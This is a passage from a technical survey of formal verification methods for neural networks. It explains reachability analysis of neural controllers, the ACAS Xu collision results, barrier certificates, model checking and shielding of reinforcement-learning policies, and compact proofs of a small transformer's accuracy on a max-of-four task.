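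3. Apply the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If none of the first N sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for N steps. An overlap may be a false alarm, so the verifier can split the starting set and try again.

### How the over-approximation grows

Suppose the controller in the small example uses the better rule u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The outputs then lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier keeps only these two ranges, it has to allow for x = 1 and u = 0.5 occurring together, so it puts x' between −1.5 and 1.5. In reality u is −0.5 when x is 1. A verifier that keeps this dependence calculates x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The gap between the two methods widens at every step:

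| Steps | Largest x, treating u as independent | Largest x, keeping the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.001 |

Both columns are sound, but the first can't be used to show that x stays small. Everett and colleagues point out that some earlier methods worked roughly like the first column, applying the controller's extreme outputs at every state. Their method instead bounds u above and below by lines that are functions of the state. In their experiments, it was five times less conservative than the best previous method and took 150 times less computing time.

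A real network is not exactly linear, so the verifier must add an error term. Suppose it can prove that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. If the starting state is x = a, where a is a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1, then u = −0.5a + 0.1b, where b is a second such symbol, and x' = 0.5a + 0.1b. The a in x and the a in u are the same symbol, so they partly cancel. The largest possible x is 0.6 after one step, and over many steps it settles at about 0.2.

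A set written in this way, as a centre plus fixed multiples of symbols between −1 and 1, is called a zonotope. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, keep the same symbols throughout the network and the physical system for this reason. Two other representations are more flexible:

- A star set also allows linear constraints on the symbols, such as a ≤ 0. It can therefore describe one case of a ReLU exactly. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use a closely related representation to compute exact reachable sets for systems with linear dynamics.
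- A Taylor model uses a polynomial in the symbols, such as 0.5a − 0.1a², plus an interval that covers the remaining error. This suits curved dynamics, such as those of a turning aircraft.

Each step can add new symbols or split a set into several cases, so a verifier must eventually simplify its sets, which loses some precision. Suppose the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses the result in the smallest upright square that contains it. Each time, the enclosing square's sides become √2 times as long. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the verifier's square has sides 16 times as long. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

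### ACAS Xu over a whole encounter

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that lead to them. If no allowed starting state is among these, the system is safe. Going backward through a neural network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. ACAS Xu has only five possible advisories, though, so a verifier can try each one and check whether the network would have issued it.

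Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used this idea to examine the 45 networks over whole encounters. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, and a collision means they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

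They also changed the system slightly, by rounding the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before each decision. All states in one grid cell then produce the same advisory, which a single forward pass reveals. The search goes as follows:

1. Take a small set of collision states and one advisory that might have been in force during the last second.
2. Run the flight equations backward for one second under that advisory.
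3. Divide the resulting set into grid cells, run the networks on each, and discard the cells where they give a different advisory.
4. Repeat with the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are out of range.

If the aircraft end up out of range, the search has found a complete path from an allowed start to a collision. The initial grid spacing was 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to check.

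The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such paths without the rounding, and the aircraft also collided under the original networks. In one case, a slow ownship starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks command a turn back into it. Developers often judge such a system by its average reduction in collisions over many simulations, which can hide collisions that the system itself causes.

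Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not help, and in one encounter an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second hit the ownship after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, so the angle in the network's input jumped from −π to π. The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" at the same moment, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

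The proof for fast aircraft covers only speeds near the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach, and it applies only if engineers add the rounding to the deployed system. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The counterexamples are stronger evidence, because they are collisions that occur with the unrounded system under favourable assumptions. They concern an early prototype's networks, as the paper's title indicates.

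Random simulation found far less than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each with the aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. They then ran another 100 batches in which the aircraft started with vertical separation and gradually lost it, and found only seven collisions in total. The ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those seven, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

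### Proofs for parts of the state space

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues proved the same networks safe in narrower conditions. They worked forward from the moment the ownship detects an intruder 8,000 feet away, with the speeds fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second and both aircraft at the same altitude. Unlike Bak and Tran, they bounded the aircraft's positions at every instant and did not round the networks' inputs.

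A set of positions can lead to several advisories, each of which gives a new set. If every set led to five advisories each second, 20 seconds would give 5^20 sets, or about 10^14. Clavière and colleagues kept the number down by merging nearby sets that had the same advisory. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes and split the boxes they couldn't prove safe into smaller ones. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. For an intruder approaching from ahead on the left or right, the share was about 75%. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a backup controller when it reaches a state without a proof.

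Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, used star sets to follow ten encounters from small sets of starting positions, and showed that the ownship stayed safe. For an intruder approaching from behind, one tool ran out of memory when both position coordinates were uncertain, so they allowed uncertainty in only one coordinate.

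These proofs are consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the two sets of results cover different speeds and starting positions. Together they show that the networks prevent collisions in many encounters but not all.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition for neural control systems runs as part of the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous systems. It compares tools without ranking them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the physical system. The table gives the best result that any tool achieved:

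| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 10 s | proved for some climb rates, violated for others |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved |
| Simple car | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | proved for one controller, violated for another |
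| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated |

All these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the periods are short. The results had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some benchmarks.

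A system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The pole on a cart has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. Each step can add to the over-approximation. CORA proved the property for a smaller starting set, with each variable's range cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the limit.

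The quadrotor results show how much the choice of method matters. CORA proved the required property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. The robot benchmark has two controllers, one trained the standard way on single points and the other on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

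### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A verifier can avoid simplifying sets into boxes or zonotopes by storing a number at every point of a grid. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, this number measures how close the system will come to failure. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the set of failure states, negative inside the set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l the system can reach between time t and a final time T, starting from x, under the most harmful disturbances and errors. If V(x, t) is positive, every run from x at time t stays safe until T.

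The calculation starts at time T, where V equals l, and works backward. One short step earlier, V(x) is the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V among the states reachable from x in that step. As the steps shrink toward zero, this rule becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares the method with NNV, a tool that uses star sets and zonotopes. Both were used to compute all states from which a small rover with a neural controller might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the other method's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the wrapping effect, since their procedure for NNV enclosed its set in a box after every step.

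The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. The rover has three, so a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points. For the quadrotor, which has 12, it would have 10^24. The solver has to estimate V between grid points, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the estimation error.

### Barrier certificates

All the analyses so far cover a limited time or follow each run to its end. A barrier certificate can prove safety for unlimited time without computing the reachable sets. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

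- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(x') ≤ B(x) whenever the system can go from x to x' in one step.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never enters an unsafe state, where B is positive. For the rule u = −0.5x, suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe beyond 2 in either direction. Then B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 at the start and more than 3 in the unsafe states. The next state is x' = 0.5x, so B(x') = 0.25x² − 1, which is never more than B(x).

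The third condition is stricter than necessary. If the network's output can differ from −0.5x by 0.1, the state can move from 0 to 0.1, and B rises from −1 to −0.99. The system is still safe, because x' is between −0.6 and 0.6 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Many methods therefore require only that B never rises from zero or below to above zero.

The hard part is finding B. Engineers long searched mainly among polynomials, but B can also be a neural network. A common way to train one has three stages:

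1. Train B on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region of interest for a state that breaks a condition.
3. Add any such state to the training data and repeat.

The process succeeds when the verifier proves that no such state exists. The samples only help to find B, while the proof covers every state in the region. The verifier also has to show that the system cannot leave the region from a state where B is zero or less. Some methods train the controller at the same time to keep B low.

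The third condition turns a question about endless runs into one about a single step. The verifier can join the controller, the dynamics and two copies of B into one function and check whether B(x') − B(x) is ever positive. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), the first method of this kind used a shallow network and a solver that represents each ReLU's two cases with a 0-or-1 variable. Later methods used solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, as Reluplex does, but these scale poorly to deep networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds instead. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

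If the search for B fails, the system may still be safe, because a suitable B may exist that the chosen network is too small to represent or that training did not find.

### Dynamics, sensors and cameras

A closed-loop proof depends on the equations for the physical system. In Bak and Tran's model, for example, aircraft start turning the instant they receive an advisory, while real aircraft first have to roll. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) therefore proposed ACAS Xu benchmarks with a simulated F-16 as well as the simple model.

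Whether a controller passes can also depend on how often it acts. The competition's pendulum controller meets its specification if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The immrax tool can only analyse controllers that act continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification. In the vertical collision benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations for most advisories. The tools always used either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so they did not check every sequence of choices.

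Sensor errors are easy to include if someone can bound them. If a sensor reports a position to within half a metre, the verifier bounds the controller's outputs over all positions within half a metre of the true one. Cameras are harder, because nobody can write down which images a camera might produce in each state.

One solution is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) did this in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene, and produces a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and worked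 out which cells can lead to which others. The result is a finite transition system that they could search over an unlimited time horizon, much like the lift.

More frequent steering decisions should help the aircraft stay on the runway, but they made its safety harder to prove:

| Decisions per second | States from which the aircraft stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
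| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

The cause is the larger number of steps, as with the pole on a cart. For continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear rule and an error margin, which an ordinary reachability tool can handle. They estimated the margins by sampling, then tried to confirm them with α,β-CROWN and another verifier. The verifiers were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells and showed that a few margins were too small. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the result only to 83%, but many of the wider margins also remained unconfirmed. The figures are therefore estimates, not complete proofs. Even with confirmed margins, a proof would cover only the images the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway or an unusual shadow.

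Lin and colleagues measured how far a camera network's estimates of position and heading were from the truth on test images from a flight simulator. They then let the errors take any values within a chosen bound, which avoids having to model the images. An aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds under any errors within a bound that covers 99.68% of those measured. A bound that covers 99.7% includes errors that can steer it off. By adjusting how strongly the controller reacts to each estimate, they found versions that keep the aircraft on the runway under the wider bound too.

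They also considered a rover on the Moon that navigates by camera at night. Its position error grows while its headlights are off, and switching them on resets the error but uses energy. From the value function, they calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. Simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid point missed many of the unsafe states. In this case the error bound of 0.1 metres per second of darkness in each direction is an assumption, and the guarantee fails if the camera network does worse.

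## Learned decision policies checked against a model of their task

The neural controllers in the previous section mostly output numbers, such as a steering angle, in systems that obey equations of motion. Many other policies choose from a short list of actions, such as left, right or wait, and chance partly determines what happens next. Developers often train these policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network through trial and error so that its actions earn more reward. Penalizing accidents during training makes them rarer but does not rule them out. To prove such a policy safe, a verifier needs both the network and a model of the task.

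### Markov decision processes

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross an icy bridge. It can creep or rush:

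| Action | Crosses | Stays put | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| creep | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| rush | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

The trained network always creeps. Let p be the probability that the robot eventually crashes. It either crashes on this attempt or stays put and faces the same situation again, so

p = 0.01 + 0.09p

This gives p = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. The figure covers every possible run, including those in which the robot slips many times, without sampling.

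The task permits a policy that always rushes, which crashes with probability 20%. The requirement "crash with probability at most 2%" therefore fails for the task as a whole, although the learned policy meets it. The Earth Observer 1 search covered everything the domain model permitted, so that if it found no violations, the result would apply to any planner. A single policy can pass a check that the whole task fails, but the result no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

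Model checkers can also calculate the lowest and highest probability over all policies, here 1.1% and 20%. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses these limits to assess policies written by language models.

### Listing the states a policy can reach

A policy often makes the search smaller, because states that only its unused actions can reach drop out. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds only the part that remains:

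1. Run the network on the initial state to get its action.
2. Look up in the MDP where this action can lead, and add those states with their probabilities.
3. Repeat for each new state until there are no more to add.
4. Pass the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of the specified event.

The result applies to the original network. The tool needs only the network's outputs, so the network can have any architecture. The tool also runs the network instead of reasoning about a formula for it, so the result accounts for the network's rounding errors, provided the deployed program computes the same way.

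Gross and colleagues tried the tool on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | falls into the water with probability 18% |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | runs out of fuel with probability 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | collides after 471 steps on average |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | collides after 546 steps on average |
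| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |

On the frozen lake, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Under the network's policy, it has about an 18% chance of falling into the water, which matches the minimum of 3/17 found by solving the MDP for the best possible policy. Test games would have shown roughly the same failure rate, but not that no policy could do better.

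The taxi's policy reaches only 3% of the task's states. In collision avoidance, three objects (the agent and two obstacles) each occupy one square of an n × n grid, and the policy can reach all n^6 arrangements. It still has fewer transitions than the full MDP, 29 million instead of 119 million on the 10 × 10 grid. This reduction mattered because Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. But a hundred times as much memory would extend the limit only to a grid of about 23 × 23.

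*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. If the robot creeps 95% of the time and rushes 5% of the time, each attempt crashes with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195 and leaves it in place with probability 0.0855. The eventual crash probability is 0.0195/(1 − 0.0855), or 2.1%. A verifier that assumed the robot always took its most likely action would report 1.1% and miss the violation of the 2% limit.

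COOL-MC can also account for an imprecise sensor. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool permits every action the network would choose at any of the three. A state can then have several permitted actions, so Storm calculates best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single probability.

### Grouping states by predicates

When there are too many states to list, a verifier can group them. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) does this with predicates, which are true-or-false facts about a state. All states that agree on every predicate form one abstract state. The tool that simplified the Java model of Deep Space 1's executive worked in a similar way. The policy's abstraction has a step from one abstract state to another if, in some real state in the first, the network chooses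 an action that can lead to a real state in the second.

Suppose a rover has x units of charge and needs y units to get home. Exploring uses one unit of charge, and the task allows it whenever x ≥ y. Driving home reduces both numbers by one. The rover must never have x < y. The predicate "x ≥ y" gives two abstract states, one safe and one unsafe. The task permits a step from safe to unsafe, because exploring with x = y = 1 leaves the rover with no charge. But if the network explores only when x > y, then x is at least y + 1 before exploring and at least y afterwards, so the policy never takes that step. The two abstract states are therefore enough to prove the policy safe for any battery size.

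To decide whether a step exists, a solver must search for a suitable state using the network's equations. Vinzent and colleagues first let the state variables take fractional values so that they could use the network verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds no solution, the step does not exist. If it finds a fractional solution, such as x = 2.4, the program splits the question into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and tries again.

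The abstraction is an over-approximation that contains every step the policy can take, so a proof about it also applies to the original network. Each solver query involves only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step. In the reported tests, bounded model checking covered at most seven steps within 12 hours, except on one small racing task.

The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 ReLUs each, and the tasks were mostly planning puzzles. In one, the policy stacks blocks and must never leave too many on the table. Vinzent and colleagues proved such policies safe from every allowed starting state. In the 8-puzzle, where the player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame, they proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. Listing the reachable states one at a time exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory on every task except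 the racing task.

These proofs required people to supply the predicates, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) counts among the method's main limitations. The same year, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool starts with no predicates and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. It then tries to follow the path with real states. This can fail because the actions cannot follow one another, or because the network would choose a different action at some point. In the second case, the tool picks another state in the same group where the network does choose the required action, adds predicates that separate the two states, and searches again.

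The tool proved 14 of 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and ran out of time on the other 7. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, given the same networks as constraints, found all 6 unsafe policies but could not prove any policy safe. Proof times grew quickly with both the task and the network, as these results for block-stacking policies that ignore the cost of moves show:

| Blocks | 16 ReLUs per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
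|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
| 6 | 4 min | 5 min | 99 min |
| 8 | 8 h | over 12 h | over 12 h |

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to policies made of many decision trees.

All this work assumes the worst outcome of every chance event, so if a move can fail, the proof has to cover failure at the worst moment. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A single path may be too unlikely to exceed the allowed limit, so a counterexample is a set of paths that all start from the same real state and whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Two paths with a probability of 3% each do not show a 6% risk if they start from different states.

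The tool finished 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours. In 10 of these, the policy was unsafe with probability at least 95%. In the other 6, the bounds on the risk were at most four percentage points apart, and the safest policy had a risk of between 17% and 19%. The method can therefore measure risk closely, but it has not yet certified a low-risk policy. Blocks fall onto the table at random in these versions of the tasks, so much of the risk may be unavoidable even for a good policy. Together, five existing probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the cases.

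### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid analysing the network at all. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball's horizontal position is below 12, and ends in an action. VIPER works as follows:

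1. Play the game with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states that occur.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose.
3. Train a new tree on all the labelled states, giving more weight to those where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visits. The weights keep the tree small. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

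Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. They could only measure its local robustness at five states, which took less than three seconds each. For a neural network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They proved that a decision tree never loses a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step. The specification requires a ball that starts in the upper half to return there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so a proof about 40 steps covers play of any length.

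The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle misses it after moving back and forth. Bastani and colleagues added a node that chooses a safer action in that situation, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the problem.

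This proof covers only the tree that replaces the network, so the developers have to deploy the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not fail on the counterexample, but they could not tell whether it failed elsewhere. A tree may also perform somewhat worse. For a simulated running robot, they extracted a tree of 9,757 nodes, which they did not verify. It scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

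### Shielding

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the policy and replace only its unsafe choices with safe ones.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the safe actions through a game against the environment. One can compute them in three steps:

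1. Start with every state in which nothing bad has happened.
2. Remove each state where every available action could lead to a bad state or one already removed.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

An action is safe if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states. For example, a robot that enters a dead-end corridor with a pursuer close behind has not been caught but can no longer escape. The procedure removes that state, so the shield blocks the step into the corridor.

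A robot that starts in one of the remaining states always has at least one safe action. The guarantee therefore holds for any policy, even an untrained one, and the network can be any size because nobody has to analyse it. The proof is about the shield and the task model, so it applies only while the shield is running and has the correct state.

On the icy bridge both actions can cause a crash, so a shield has to allow some risk. With a limit of 3%, it would block rushing and allow creeping. But a limit on each decision does not limit the total risk. Suppose the robot can also test the ice, which crashes it with probability 1% and otherwise leaves it where it is. Testing once and then creeping has a total risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.011, or 2.1%, so the shield allows the test. It will allow the next test for the same reason, and a policy that keeps testing forever will crash with probability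 1. To enforce a total limit, the shield must also track the risk already taken.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the task model from small grid games and computes the shield once, before training. In one game, the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. In another, it has to avoid an adversary, and the shield lets it learn the task without having to learn by trial and error how to escape.

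### Sizes reached by 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls scale the main bottleneck for proofs over many steps and reports that shields have worked mainly in small, discrete tasks. Proofs over many steps have no standard benchmark, so there is no agreed record for the largest task verified.

The 2026 examples are small. Vinzent and colleagues' largest tasks had eight blocks or eight tiles, no more than in 2022. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool of the same name to maintaining a network of bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a model of intensive care with only hundreds of states, few enough for a model checker to search them all. COOL-MC had already handled 1.77 million states in 2022.

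Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the same situation can lead to different actions depending on what the network remembers. Each state of the chain therefore has to include the memory. A recurrent network stores its memory as many real numbers. These values may never repeat exactly, so the list of states can grow without end. Marzari and colleagues point out that over-approximating the memory causes false alarms, because it includes memories that no real history could produce.

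### When the task model is unknown or wrong

All these guarantees depend on the task model. If creeping crashes the robot with probability 0.03 instead of the modelled 0.01, and leaves it in place as often as before, its eventual crash probability is 3.3%, so the proof of "at most 2%" holds for the modelled bridge but not the real one. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated. Bastani and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for robots, because engineers have equations of motion for most of them. A game's code defines its dynamics exactly. But nobody can write down how a patient will respond to a drug, so the sepsis model relies on estimates from hospital records.

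Engineers can respond by measuring the probabilities and carrying the uncertainty through the calculation. Suppose they record about 4,000 attempts at creeping across the bridge, about 40 of which end in a crash. They can then be about 95% confident that an attempt crashes with probability between 0.005 and 0.015 and leaves the robot in place with probability between 0.08 and 0.10. The eventual crash probability is then at most 0.015/0.90, or 1.7%, so they can still be about 95% confident that the 2% limit holds. However, these trials cover only one action in one state, and the result assumes that the ice doesn't change.

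A program can also learn the whole model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* builds an approximate model from the runs seen so far and updates the shield during training. This prevents some accidents, but the shield can miss a danger that has not yet appeared in the data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites a method by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez that learns a small, discrete model of the task together with a simplified policy. The method uses samples to bound how far the model's probabilities can be from the real ones. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and applies to the simplified policy.

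Such error bounds must be very tight for long tasks. If the model's probabilities for each step can be off by at most ε in total, the probability of an event within N steps can be off by up to Nε. An error of 0.001 per step allows an error of 10 percentage points over 100 steps and 100 points over 1,000 steps, at which point the bound no longer guarantees anything.

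## A small transformer proved over all its inputs

A guarantee about a policy requires a model of the task, but a question about a text-reading network's outputs does not, because the possible inputs are all the lists of symbols the network accepts. Researchers have proved how often some very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, answer correctly across all possible inputs.

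A transformer reads a list of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token and its position into a list of numbers. In an attention step, it gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the information at those positions. Large transformers repeat this in many layers. At the end, the transformer scores every token in its vocabulary and predicts the one with the highest score.

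With a vocabulary of 64 tokens and four positions, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. With 50,000 tokens and 100 positions, which is a short prompt for a language model, there are about 10^470 possible inputs (50,000^100). A computer that tried 10^18 of them a second would need more than 10^444 years.

### How the network finds the largest number

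In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention step and no ReLUs. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. Gross and colleagues found that these networks pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. When a number goes up by one, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. For the list 3, 10, 7, 9, this gives:

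| Number | Relative weight | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 76% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.025 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |

The copying step raises each number's score roughly in proportion to its share of the attention, so 10 gets the highest score. The closest case is a list with one 10 and three 9s, where 10 gets 53% of the attention and 9 gets 47%. The rest of the network has only small effects, such as the last number's direct influence on the scores. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but lists that contain only such numbers make up about 0.01% of all possible lists.

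### Shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million lists. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never outputs a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one network. They need to prove the theorem only once, and then run the program on each new network. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in its run.

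The brute-force program tries every list. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra position in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the list 5, 2, 9, 7, and compare the right answer, 9, with a wrong one, such as 8. If we ignore the order of the numbers, 9 scores higher than 8 whenever this sum is positive:

A + g(5) + g(2)

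Each position contributes one term. The term g(5) is the relative weight of the 5 times the amount by which it favours 9 over 8, including the last number's direct influence. A is the combined contribution of the largest number, 9, and the last number, 7. Two simpler lists have the same largest and last numbers:

- 5, 5, 9, 7 gives A + 2g(5).
- 2, 2, 9, 7 gives A + 2g(2).

The sum for the original list is the average of the sums for the two simpler lists. If the network is right on both simpler lists, both sums are positive, so their average is positive and the network is right on the original list.

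The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64^3 (262,144) ways to choose them. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

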